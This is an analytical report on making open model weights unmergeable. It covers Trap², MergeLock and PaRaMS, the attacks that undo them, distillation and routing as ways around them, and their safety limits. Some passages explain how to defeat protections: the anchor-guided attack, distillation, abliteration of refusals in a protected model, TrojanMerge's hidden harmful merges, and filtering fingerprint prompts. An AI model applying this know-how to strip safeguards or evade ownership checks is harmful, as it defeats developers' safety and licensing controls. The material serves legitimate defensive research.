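Two stronger attacks used 64 images per task. One fine-tuned the merged model on those images. The other, ProDistill, learned a separate merging coefficient for every weight to make the merged model's internal features resemble those of the separate models. The results are for small CLIP adapters, averaged over all eight tasks.

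| Method | Ordinary merge | Merge with Trap² |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, no data | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| RegMean | 49.1% | 9.5% |
| Chain of Merges | 64.8% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuning after the merge | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| ProDistill | 73.8% | 49.2% |

Jang and colleagues emphasise that the last two methods lifted the protected merge only a few points above the base model's 42.5%, whereas the ordinary merge gained 14 and 31 points. The protection clearly makes the free-rider's merge much less accurate. But when the fine-tuning started from the task arithmetic merge, it recovered 22 points of lost accuracy with only 512 images.

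The paper reports no result for fine-tuning the base model on the same 512 images, which makes the 45.5% hard to interpret. If the base model reached 50% that way, a free-rider with data would have no reason to repair the merge, and the 45.5% would mostly measure how bad a starting point the merge is.

The ProDistill average also combines very different results across tasks. The recovered model scored 70.7% with a protected textures adapter, only three points below the unprotected result. It scored 64.2% with a protected aircraft adapter and 20.4% with a protected traffic-sign adapter. Jang and colleagues do not explain why the textures adapter lost almost all its protection.

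### Keeping the protected update at full strength

Because Trap² punishes changes in the strength of its own update, a free-rider could leave that strength at 1 and shrink only their own update:

θ_base + τ_def + c × τ_fr

where c is small. Jang and colleagues did not test this. Their coefficient search always included 1, but it applied the same coefficient to all eight updates. When they blended two adapters, the proportions added up to 1, so the free-rider's update could gain strength only as the protected one lost it.

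Judging by the two-weight network, such a merge might work only partly. Suppose the free-rider's update adds 0.05 to each weight. With the ordinary solution, the product rises from 1.2 to 1.145 × 1.145 = 1.31. With the cancelling solution, it rises to 12.05 × 0.15 = 1.81, because the product is very sensitive to changes in the small second weight. Setting c to 0.2 lowers the product to 12.01 × 0.11 = 1.32, but keeps only a fifth of the free-rider's update. If real Trap² updates also rely on cancellation, other people's updates could disrupt it. If the sensitivity is mostly confined to the direction of τ_def, the attack would succeed easily.

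The closest evidence comes from the methods that set their own coefficients. Chain of Merges often gave the protected adapter at least as much weight as its unprotected counterpart and still reached only 32.3%. ProDistill could keep every protected coefficient at 1. But both methods were merging for eight tasks at once, and a free-rider who wants to add one skill to a protected model has an easier problem.

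A free-rider could also repair the adapter before merging it. In these experiments, all the fine-tuning came after the merge had already damaged the model. The protected adapter is accurate on its own, and a short round of training could make it accurate at several strengths by adding the loss terms that Trap² subtracts. This would require images from the owner's task but not labels, since the protected model can supply those. It is unknown how many images and training steps this would take.

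### The anchor-guided attack with nothing to invert

The attack by Guo and colleagues cancels a secret matrix, but Trap² doesn't use one. A free-rider can still run the attack, because its least-squares fit gives the same answer with or without a secret matrix. The fit returns the Trap² update minus the part, normally small, that lies in the column space of the fine-tuned weights. The neuron-matching step would probably change nothing, because the adapters for CLIP alter only attention. So the free-rider would usually keep most of the scale-sensitive update.

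The exception would be an update whose protection lies in the part that the anchor-guided fit removes, which is possible in attention. Rescaling a query weight from 2 to 20 and a key weight from 3 to 0.3 leaves their product at 6. As an update, this adds 18 to the query weight and subtracts 2.7 from the key weight. Applying half of the update, which is the same as averaging the rescaled weights with the originals, roughly triples the product. The update therefore works at full strength and fails at half. Trap² trains the query and key matrices, so it could produce a rough version of this rescaling in a few directions of each head, and the anchor-guided fit would remove it. This can't be the only mechanism, because Trap² also protects ConvNeXt, which has no attention.

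Guo and colleagues did not test their attack on Trap², and no later test appears to have come out by December 2026. Of the defences they attacked, MergeGuard is the most similar to Trap² because neither uses a secret matrix. The attack only partly undid MergeGuard. Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning relies on secret matrices as well as training, so the attack's success or failure against it would be weak evidence about Trap².

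### Training cost and stated limits

Each Trap² training step evaluates the model twice, once with the update at full strength and once with it at a random strength. On a single graphics card, this made a step take 1.72 times as long as in ordinary adapter training, with almost no extra memory. Jang and colleagues also measured how long each method took to reach an accuracy that both could reach. Trap² was faster on five of the eight datasets. It took 5 minutes on Aircraft, compared with 33 for ordinary training, but 140 minutes on Cars, compared with 38.

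Trap² may look faster partly because it was compared with a weak baseline. In the timing runs, ordinary training peaked at 38.1% on Aircraft, although the ordinary adapter in the main experiments scored 51.7%. The Trap² adapter scored about 52% in both. The scores come from different sets of images, but a gap of nearly 14 points for one method and less than one for the other suggests that the ordinary timing run went poorly. The timings also come from a single run per dataset. To choose λ, an owner has to try two values for an adapter or four for full fine-tuning, and each value requires another training run.

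Jang and colleagues list the tuning of λ and the small range of language models they tested as limitations. Their method also assumes that everyone uses the same version of the base model, and they did not study what happens if it changes after the owner publishes an adapter. Trap² also has no way to let chosen partners merge. The owner of a MergeLock-protected model can give partners the secret matrices, but no key turns a Trap² update back into an ordinary one, so its owner would have to train a second, unprotected adapter and send that instead.

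## Ways to reuse a protected model without merging its weights

The defences all try to preserve a protected model's standalone accuracy, so anyone who downloads it can still run it and record its answers. A free-rider can train another model on those answers, run the protected model alongside their own, or continue training it on new data. These methods all take more resources than a merge, but if the difference is small, blocking the merge does not benefit the owner much.

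### Distilling first and merging afterwards

Distillation gets around a merging defence by producing an unprotected copy of the model. The free-rider collects unlabelled inputs of the kind the owner's model handles, such as photographs of house numbers, runs the protected model on each one, and saves its answer as the label. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the public base model on the labelled inputs. This copy differs from the base model only by ordinary fine-tuning, without shuffled neurons or attention weights multiplied by a secret matrix, so the free-rider can merge it in the usual way.

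Wei and colleagues tested distillation against their own defence, PaRaMS. They distilled the small CLIP model for house numbers from their realignment test, protected by the PaRaMS variant that zeroes a tenth of the weights, and merged the copy with the same six models. Merged accuracy was 82.27%, close to the 84.13% of an unprotected merge and far above what realignment had achieved. The researchers expect distillation to defeat any defence that maintains standalone performance.

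That expectation is reasonable, because the procedure uses the protected weights only to run the model. It therefore matters most for the defences that the anchor-guided attack does not fully undo or has not been tried on, such as Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning and Trap². But the test covered only one image classifier with ten possible answers, which is among the easiest kinds of model to copy. A language model has skills that show up only on certain prompts, and the copy will learn only those that the free-rider's prompts bring out.

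### Whether a free-rider would bother

On Wei and colleagues' computer, merging two small CLIP models took 1.59 seconds, while distilling one took 3.82 hours. For the larger CLIP model, merging took 5.08 seconds and distillation took 11.42 hours. Fine-tuning from the base model with ordinary labels took about two thirds as long as distillation. Since distillation also requires data, Wei and colleagues conclude that "reasonable free-riders have little motivation" to do it and would train a new model instead.

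The conclusion holds for someone who already has good labels for the owner's task, because fine-tuning on them directly would save time. But that person had little need for the owner's model, so the argument is strongest when the owner has little to protect.

Distillation, which trains a new model on the protected model's outputs, can save a free-rider money when labels are the main expense. Suppose a company paid specialists $5 per scan to label 50,000 medical scans, for a total of $250,000. A free-rider with 50,000 unlabelled scans could label them with the protected model in minutes, then train a new model overnight on one graphics card. Wei and colleagues say in their appendix that distillation needs the owner's private training data, but the attack they describe needs only unlabelled data of the same kind. For a language model, that data would be prompts, which are usually much easier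 to write than expert answers.

The extra computing time is also partly avoidable. Distillation was probably slower because the protected model had to label every image in each of the 50 passes over the data. A free-rider who labelled each image once and saved the results would need little more computing time than fine-tuning takes.

Research on a related problem, publishing weights that resist further training, excludes distillation more explicitly. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, state that no defence can withstand an attacker who has the resources to distil the model, and they consider only attackers with much smaller budgets. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also exclude attackers who can distil the model.

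Excluding distillation makes more sense for papers that protect a whole pretrained model, such as Sakamoto and colleagues', than for merging defences. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling such a model costs about as much as pretraining it, which few people can afford. A merging defence protects only what the owner added to a public base model, so a free-rider has to copy only the fine-tuning, which took less than half a day even for the larger CLIP model. The usual assumption that a free-rider can't afford distillation therefore amounts to assuming that they can't afford to fine-tune, although they are supposed to have a fine-tuned model of their own.

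Sakamoto and colleagues point out that several attackers may cooperate, with one recovering an unlocked model and passing it to the rest. Likewise, if someone uploads a distilled copy of a protected model, everybody else can merge that copy in seconds without repeating the distillation.

### Running whole models together

A free-rider can also leave the protected model unchanged and combine it with other models through their outputs. A router is a small classifier or a set of rules that sends each request to the model best suited to it. An ensemble runs several models on the same request and combines their answers, for example by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible next word. Neither method adds weights together, so the models don't need to share a basin, a base model or even an architecture.

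Routing and ensembling both take more memory than merging, and ensembling also takes more computation. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Eight fine-tuned versions merged into one still take up 14 gigabytes, but a router that keeps all eight in memory needs 112 gigabytes. The router runs only one version per request, so it adds little computation. An ensemble needs the same 112 gigabytes and about eight times the computation.

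A router can be considerably more accurate than a merge. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, eight separate small CLIP models averaged 88.81% on their own tasks, while an unprotected merge of all eight averaged 67.23%. A router that always picked the right model would also average 88.81%. Picking the right model is trivial on this kind of test because the evaluation supplies the list of possible answers for each task, and the lists are easy to tell apart, with car models in one and digits in another.

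Ensembles suit models that answer the same kind of question. Suppose a specialist gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, while a general model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so the ensemble picks the correct word. If the specialist had given the correct word only 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, the averages would be 0.45 and 0.55, and the ensemble would pick the wrong word. The free-rider can give the specialist more weight, but needs a way to tell when to trust it, and the ensemble then starts to resemble a router.

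Adapters avoid most of the memory needed to store several full models. They are usually a small fraction of the base model's size, so a free-rider can keep one copy of the base model and many adapters, and switch on whichever adapter each request needs. This also works against Trap², because the router always applies the protected adapter alone and at full strength, which is how its owner trained it to work.

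Without merging, the free-rider loses the ability to have both skills available at once in a single set of weights. Someone who merges a mathematics model with a programming model may want a program in which every line depends on the mathematics. A router would have to switch models partway through, or have one model write out the mathematics and pass it to the other as text. A merged model is also easier to publish as one file and fits on smaller devices. Wei and colleagues also worry that merging hides where a skill came from. A router has to keep the owner's model intact, so the owner could recognise it, at least if the free-rider published the weights.

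### Training the protected model further

The free-rider in these papers already has a fine-tuned model, and often still has the data used to train it. They could fine-tune the protected model on that data and get both skills in one set of weights without merging. The protected model may lose some of its original skill in the process, as models often do when they learn tasks one after another, but the merging defences were not designed to prevent this kind of fine-tuning.

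Some of them might get in the way by accident. When one weight matrix is very large and its partner very small, a normal training step can change the output far too much. Sakamoto and colleagues show how to remove the imbalance without the base model. The attacker multiplies the two matrices together, which cancels the owner's secret matrix, and splits the product evenly by singular value decomposition. In the single-number example, the owner turned a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 into 20 and 0.3. Their product is 6, and an even split gives 2.45 and 2.45. (With rotary position encoding, the attacker is limited to the same few query-key transformations as the owner.)

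Deliberately blocking further training has proved difficult. Rosati and colleagues took versions of Llama-3.1-8B in which other researchers had suppressed knowledge relevant to biological weapons, then trained them to recover it. With a typical step size, nine of these versions rose from 20–34% to 61–64% on a multiple-choice test after an average of 70 training steps or fewer. Rosati and colleagues also propose their own method of blocking training, which inflates parts of the weight matrices and inserts extra layers to compensate. But they prove that an informed attacker can undo a broad class of such methods, including theirs, by making the model larger in proportion.

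DLR-Lock, Sakamoto and colleagues' method, makes training more resource-intensive instead of trying to prevent it. It replaces each feed-forward layer with a deep stack of very thin layers that together compute nearly the same function. Running the model allows each layer's values to be discarded after use, but training requires keeping them in memory to compute the gradients. For a feed-forward layer of 151 million weights acting on vectors of 4,096 numbers, thin layers with 64 neurons each would give a stack about 285 layers deep. Sakamoto and colleagues tried several attacks, including distilling the stacks back into ordinary layers, and found that fine-tuning remained resource-intensive after each one. This affects everyone who fine-tunes the model, including people the owner would like to help.

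### Teacher Scrambling

If an owner could make fine-tuning impractical, distillation would be an attacker's obvious next step. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, assumes that attackers have the weights but cannot modify them, and presents a method intended to make the published model a poor teacher.

Teacher Scrambling targets the information in a model's outputs beyond its top answer. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A student model can also learn from the order of the unlikely options. For a photograph of a 7, a digit classifier might give 0.90 to 7, 0.07 to 1 and 0.02 to 9. A student trained on these probabilities, rather than on the label "7" alone, can learn that this 7 looks rather like a 1. Teacher Scrambling adds a logit rank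 scrambling loss to the training loss, which is meant to stop students from learning anything from this order while keeping the model just as useful for its tasks. The classifier might then give 0.90 to 7, 0.07 to 4 and 0.02 to 0.

The paper compares its distilled students with students trained by label smoothing, which gives the correct answer most of the probability and divides the rest equally among the others. With ten digits, the correct digit might get 0.9 and each other digit about 0.011. These labels are as soft as a teacher's, but they don't show which wrong answers are more plausible. Students of a scrambled teacher did worse than students trained with label smoothing, and the paper concludes that this defeats the purpose of distilling.

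That conclusion assumes the attacker already has the correct answers, which label smoothing needs. An attacker without them can apply label smoothing to the scrambled model's top answer and ignore the order of the rest. In the example, the attacker keeps the 7 and gives the other nine digits 0.011 each. This should work about as well as label smoothing with true labels, apart from the teacher's mistakes. When Wei and colleagues distilled PaRaMS, they also trained on labels that the protected model had inferred, so scrambling the unlikely options would probably not have stopped them.

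For generated text, the attacker can train on answers the protected model writes. The owner could interfere by scrambling the model's higher-ranked word choices, but in ordinary writing the second or third choice is often a good word, so users who let the model choose among its likely options would get worse text. If the owner scrambles only the very unlikely words, the answers stay good and remain useful for training.

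The assumption about the weights is an even bigger weakness, because attackers have so far retrained protected models easily. It also doesn't fit the merging scenario, in which the free-rider can edit every weight. Someone who can fine-tune the scrambled model has less reason to distil it.

### Later attempts to make a model a poor teacher

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Teacher Scrambling. The closest later work, *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning to change how a model writes. During training, the model gets one reward for solving the task and another for writing text to which a much smaller model assigns low probability. A penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. The resulting teacher still gets the answers right, but gives misleading guidance to student models that reason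 differently.

The table gives accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. In ordinary distillation the student learns from the original teacher, and the table shows the better of two versions.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, original | Teacher, altered | Student before distillation | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, altered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12B and 4B | 63.9% | 64.9% | 41.3% | 49.5% | 16.5% |
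| Qwen3, 8B and 1.7B | 62.5% | 65.1% | 52.6% | 50.2% | 21.5% |

Students of the altered teachers often reached a correct intermediate result, then changed it to a wrong one when rechecking it. When the teachers continued from the same point, they kept the correct result 89% to 95% of the time. The altered Gemma teacher also became worse at evaluating the student's work, rating a wrong solution as more likely than a correct one on 38.5% of the problems, up from 22.8%.

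The teachers did not always keep their own abilities, though. When Zhan and colleagues trained the Qwen teacher only on mathematics, it scored 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.5% for the original. The Gemma teacher's score hardly changed.

Much of this may not apply to a free-rider who wants to merge. Zhan and colleagues call the gap between teacher and student the most fundamental reason distillation fails, and their students were about a third or a fifth of the teacher's size. The free-rider needs a copy of the same size as the protected model and would train it from the same base, so most of that gap would disappear. The students in the main experiments also learned from the teacher's probabilities. A free-rider could instead train on the teacher's written solutions, keeping only those that reach the right answer.

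Other recent work concerns closed models, whose owners see every query and can hide the probabilities. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) alters a model's logits before users see them. In some of its tests, students trained on both true labels and altered logits did worse than students trained on the labels alone. As with Teacher Scrambling, an attacker who noticed this could ignore the logits. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the model's written reasoning. Paraphrasing the text with a model called DIPPER did not remove the effect, so an attacker may need to do more than reword the teacher's answers.

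These tests mostly assume an attacker who makes little effort. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that earlier studies let the attacker send each prompt only once and train a student with no further steps. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the attacker trains the student further with reinforcement learning. Open weights give the attacker even more of an advantage, because they can run the model as often as they like without the owner knowing and read its internal activations as well as its answers.

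### What it would take to block all reuse

NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025) brought together research on language models that nobody can distil, fine-tune, compress or edit. A router could still send queries to a model with all of these properties. To prevent that, the owner would have to control where and how people run the model, for example by requiring special hardware or a connection to the owner's server. People could then no longer use the weights independently, and independent use is much of the reason for publishing weights.

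According to Sakamoto and colleagues, open weights let people run a model on different hardware and software, inspect and audit it, build on it as a checkpoint, and fine-tune it. Blocking merging removes only a small part of this, while blocking fine-tuning removes much more, because adapting a model to a new language or a private set of documents uses the same training methods as extending a competitor's product.

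Distillation is harder still to separate from normal use. A company that saves a protected model's answers to its customers' questions has also built a training set. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for closed models, where the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. An owner can make the probabilities less informative or the reasoning harder to learn from, but users still need correct answers, and a student model can learn from those alone. Withholding the weights doesn't prevent distillation either. Javaheri and colleagues used simple attacks to extract reasoning skills from existing closed models, with data that anyone can easily get through the companies' public interfaces.

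## Whether unmergeable releases could limit what open models add up to

Besides protecting an owner's investment, unmergeable weights might benefit the public if they kept people from combining narrow open models into one that is more general or less safe than any of the originals.

The defence papers mostly focus on protecting the model's owner. Li and colleagues describe free-riders who merge models into commercial products even though the models' licences forbid commercial use. Wang and colleagues also start from intellectual property, but add that an attacker could merge in a harmful model to weaken the original's safety training, or exploit a merge to extract personal information from the training data.

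*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* makes the safety argument most explicitly. A developer can test a model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and attach conditions to its use, but someone who merges its update with other people's updates gets a new model that nobody has tested. Jang and colleagues call this problem a "governance gap". If protected weights failed in every merge, people could use only the models that developers had evaluated. Their experiments do not test this part of the case because they measure accuracy on image and arithmetic tasks rather than refusals.

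### How much merging weakens safety training

Merging can produce an unsafe model when someone sets out to make one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents TrojanMerge, which hides parts of an attack in models that are each safe when used alone. The merged models gave harmful responses at rates of up to 85.4%. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list merging among the changes known to impair safety, citing a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch".

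Ordinary merges look much less worrying. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific versions of Llama 2 on a standard set of harmful requests. None complied, at either of two model sizes. All five versions came from base models already trained to refuse, and the merged models retained that behavior. Refusal can even displace other skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), merging a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify harmful text produced a model that still refused but could no longer classify.

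Safety training is also easy to lose without any merging. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes how an adapter trained on ordinary specialist data, with no safety examples, can remove a model's refusals.

Unmergeable weights would do little to stop TrojanMerge, because the attacker publishes the models that carry the attack and would leave them mergeable. An honest developer who protected a model would keep only that model out of such a merge. The TrojanMerge paper recommends checking models before a merge, looking for anomalies during it, and using merging algorithms that preserve safety constraints.

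### Deterring a free-rider and stopping a determined actor

The two aims also require different amounts of protection. Suppose a free-rider could train a substitute for the owner's model for $2,000. A defence that costs $20 to break achieves little, but one that costs $3,000 to break is enough to keep the owner's work out of the free-rider's product, because the free-rider will either train the substitute or give up.

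Now suppose that someone wants the same combination of skills for a harmful purpose. This person can also spend $2,000 on a substitute, and then has the combination. Raising the cost of breaking the defence to $1 million would change nothing. If B is the cost of breaking the defence and R is the cost of the cheapest other route to the same result, a determined actor pays

min(B, R)

and the defence can raise only B. Since distillation and routing count as other routes, R is often low. For the defences that rely on secret matrices, B is low as well, because the attack by Guo and colleagues needs no training and no data.

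The number of people who get past a defence matters more for free-riding than for safety. Li and colleagues assume an adversary with little data and computing power, which fairly describes many free-riders. If a defence stops 99% of the 1,000 people who would have merged a model, the model's owner has only 10 free-riders to deal with. But if one of those 10 uploads a dangerous merged model, anyone can download it.

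Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, consider safeguards on open weights in general and distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users need no skill to get around them. A defence against dangerous combinations therefore has to hold against the most capable group.

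### What a public base model already provides

Merging mainly works among models fine-tuned from the same base, so anyone who can merge them already has that base and its general abilities. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) calls the public base model the "Safety Floor" for this reason. The paper merges instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share rose, safety scores on a toxic-language test fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a hazardous-knowledge test hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper concludes that such merges add no new risk because the base model was already public.

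This reasoning holds for merging a model with its own base, but not for every merge. A specialist's update may contain knowledge that the base model lacks, and TrojanMerge shows that two harmless updates can do damage when combined. Still, the reasoning undercuts the idea that blocking merges would keep general ability out of reach.

Someone who wants a broadly capable model also has better options than assembling one from small specialists. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every rival in blind tests of frontend coding. Moonshot published the full weights on July 27, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the same month that the leading open-weight models were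 only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. By contrast, merged models in the defence papers usually score below the specialists they combine.

The proposal would also work only if almost every developer took part. To add a common skill such as programming to a model by merging, a person needs only one unprotected model that has it. If ten developers publish comparable programming models and each independently has a 90% chance of protecting theirs, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Developers also cannot recall unprotected models that people have already downloaded.

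### Specialist skills with no public substitute

The argument from public models is weakest for a skill that only one published model has. For example, a hospital might train a model on scans that nobody else can obtain. Blocking merges then protects something valuable, even if other developers allow merging.

Resistance to merging offers less protection when a specialist skill is dangerous by itself. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on unpublished data about pathogens. An unmergeable version would still work alone, so anyone could use the dangerous knowledge from the day of release. The protection could prevent only harms that require combining this skill with another in the same set of weights, and a router between separate models can often replace a merge. For most dangerous specialists, whether to publish the weights at all matters more than whether they can be merged.

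An owner might instead worry that someone will merge a useful specialist with an "uncensored" model to remove its refusals. Blocking merges wouldn't protect the refusals either, because they can be removed without merging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights, with no training or merging. The edit removes one direction from what each layer writes into the residual stream. In a MergeLock model, the edit multiplies the published output matrix B⁻¹W_O on the right by a projection N, giving B⁻¹W_O N. The secret matrix B still cancels, so the result is the same as editing the unprotected model.

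### What other people would lose

Many people merge models for reasons that no owner would object to. Tse and colleagues count adaptation to neglected languages and specialised professional tasks among the main benefits of open weights, and merging is one of the least compute-intensive ways to combine such adaptations. A defence against merging affects a volunteer who wants to add Swahili to a medical model as much as it affects a competitor.

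Some of these uses improve safety. Song and Zheng describe merging as a way to bring language models closer to human values with little computation. In the studies they survey, blends of models trained on human feedback often scored better on overall preference measures than either original model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* blends each model with its own base so that its stated confidence better matches its accuracy. This kind of repair applies the update at partial strength, which Trap² would rule out.

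Tests of PaRaMS and Trap² showed that protected models can also ruin the other skills in a merge. Jang and colleagues recommend a warning label, but it could disappear when people upload modified versions. Tse and colleagues report that the use restrictions on original models do not reliably survive such uploads.

Unmergeable releases would also make some audits harder. Function-preserving transformations don't change a model's answers, so auditors can still test it by asking questions. But some auditors also inspect the weights. They may compare a model with its base to see what fine-tuning changed, and Casper and colleagues describe tools that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights. After MergeLock, most of the difference from the base model comes from the secret matrices. An auditor would have to undo their effect, which is also what a free-rider wants to do, or ask the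 owner for the key. Someone who had copied a model in breach of its licence could use the same transformations to make the copy harder to recognise.

### Licences that forbid derivatives

Owners can prohibit merging in the licence. Li and colleagues cite CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. They also cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case in which a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. Enforcing a model's licence this way depends on copyright covering the weights.

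A licence that restricts merging doesn't break anyone's merge by accident, and the owner can grant exceptions by email. The owner can enforce it only against people they can identify and sue, so it works against a company with a product to sell but does little to stop an anonymous uploader with harmful intentions. Many developers of strong open models don't want such a restriction. DeepSeek, for instance, releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which allows modification and commercial use.

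European law fits the worry about combinations better. As Tse and colleagues explain, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A person who merged narrow models into something much more general could therefore take on a provider's legal duties. The rule applies to the merged model, so the people who published the original models don't have to foresee every combination.

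### Fingerprints that survive a merge

To enforce a licence, an owner has to show that a merged model contains their work. *FPEdit* (2025) argues that licences need technical checks of a model's origin to back them up. The usual tool is a fingerprint, such as a secret prompt that only the owner's model answers in a particular way. Some methods instead inspect the suspect model's weights, which isn't possible if a company offers only paid access to the model over the internet.

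Whether a fingerprint survives merging depends heavily on its design. HashChain uses natural-sounding prompts. When *DNF* (2026) tested it on the language model Mistral, its fingerprints had largely vanished when the fingerprinted model made up half of a task arithmetic merge or 60% of a TIES merge. *CTCC* (2025) reports that HashChain failed even when the fingerprinted model made up 80%. IF, a method that uses rare tokens, held up much better in the *DNF* tests. *ForgetMark* (2026) trains a model to forget particular facts and uses the gaps as a fingerprint. This fingerprint resisted merging but gradually faded with further fine-tuning.

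The strongest recent result comes from *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026). The test blended Qwen3-1.7B-Base, as the owner's model, with Qwen3-1.7B in varying proportions. Results were scored by AUC, where 1.0 means the test perfectly separates copies from unrelated models and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The new method scored 1.0 at every proportion tested, while an older method, TRAP (unrelated to Trap²), fell to chance. However, Qwen3-1.7B is a further-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so it may already carry some of what the fingerprint detects. Blending with a more distant relative would be a harder test.

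A free-rider who knows about fingerprints can also try to block the prompts an owner uses to check for them. MergePrint optimises its secret prompts to survive merging, which makes them look unnatural. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested a filter that rejects unnatural text before it reaches the model. This defeated MergePrint even when the filter was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Natural prompts pass the filter but may not survive a merge, so owners face a trade-off.

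Li and colleagues object that fingerprints act only after the misuse has happened. That may be soon enough for an owner who wants payment or credit, but it is too late for a dangerous model, because copies stay in circulation regardless of who made it. An owner can also combine a fingerprint with PaRaMS or MergeLock, which leave the model's answers unchanged, so the fingerprint's secret prompts still work. If a free-rider undid the protection and merged the model, the fingerprint would probably remain.

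### Adoption so far

As of December 2026, no laboratory, model hub or regulator appears to have adopted or proposed unmergeable weights. The idea has remained in research papers, even though several organisations have recently set out plans to manage the risks of open releases.

DeepSeek published such a policy on December 3, 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model can be released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats it needs further analysis, mitigations and approval from an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed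 models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a safety margin. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the company will test models without the filters that run on its servers, since those filters don't come with the download.

Neither report mentions protection against merging. The policy does make the public-base argument part of a release decision, because a model adds little risk in an area where a stronger one is already available. Rating each area separately also identifies specialist models that are unremarkable overall but lead in a dangerous area. But the policy compares a model with only one existing model at a time, which gives little indication of what several could do together.

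The framework by Tse and colleagues, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists merging among the changes evaluators should try when testing how dangerous a modified model could become. Its mitigations include filtering training data, training models to resist tampering and releasing models in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights last. The closest the framework comes to the worry about combinations is a warning that small increases in risk can add up across successive releases. It recommends that developers periodically review their release thresholds.

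Research agendas have similar priorities. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight safety, and making models unmergeable isn't among them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, urges developers to build safeguards into the weights, such as unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It describes these methods as early-stage.

### The record of safeguards against harmful fine-tuning

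Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning have had much more attention than merging defences, and some are already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI reported that versions it had fine-tuned for misuse did not reach its threshold for high capability.

Papers that propose such safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred training steps. Even a safeguard that held for thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat. Defences against merging also did well in the papers that introduced them, but much worse when Guo and colleagues tried to undo them.

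*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards before training made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added afterwards did. The model had never learned the material, so an attacker could not recover it from the weights, although the model could still use a textbook or paper supplied with the question. An unmergeable model, however, has to contain the skill it is meant to protect.

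Merging could also threaten filtered models. An attacker could train an adapter on the material removed from the training data and publish it, and anyone could then add it to the filtered base model in seconds. Making other models unmergeable wouldn't help, since the attacker controls the adapter and the base model has to accept adapters to be useful. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested merging as an attack on tamper-resistant models.
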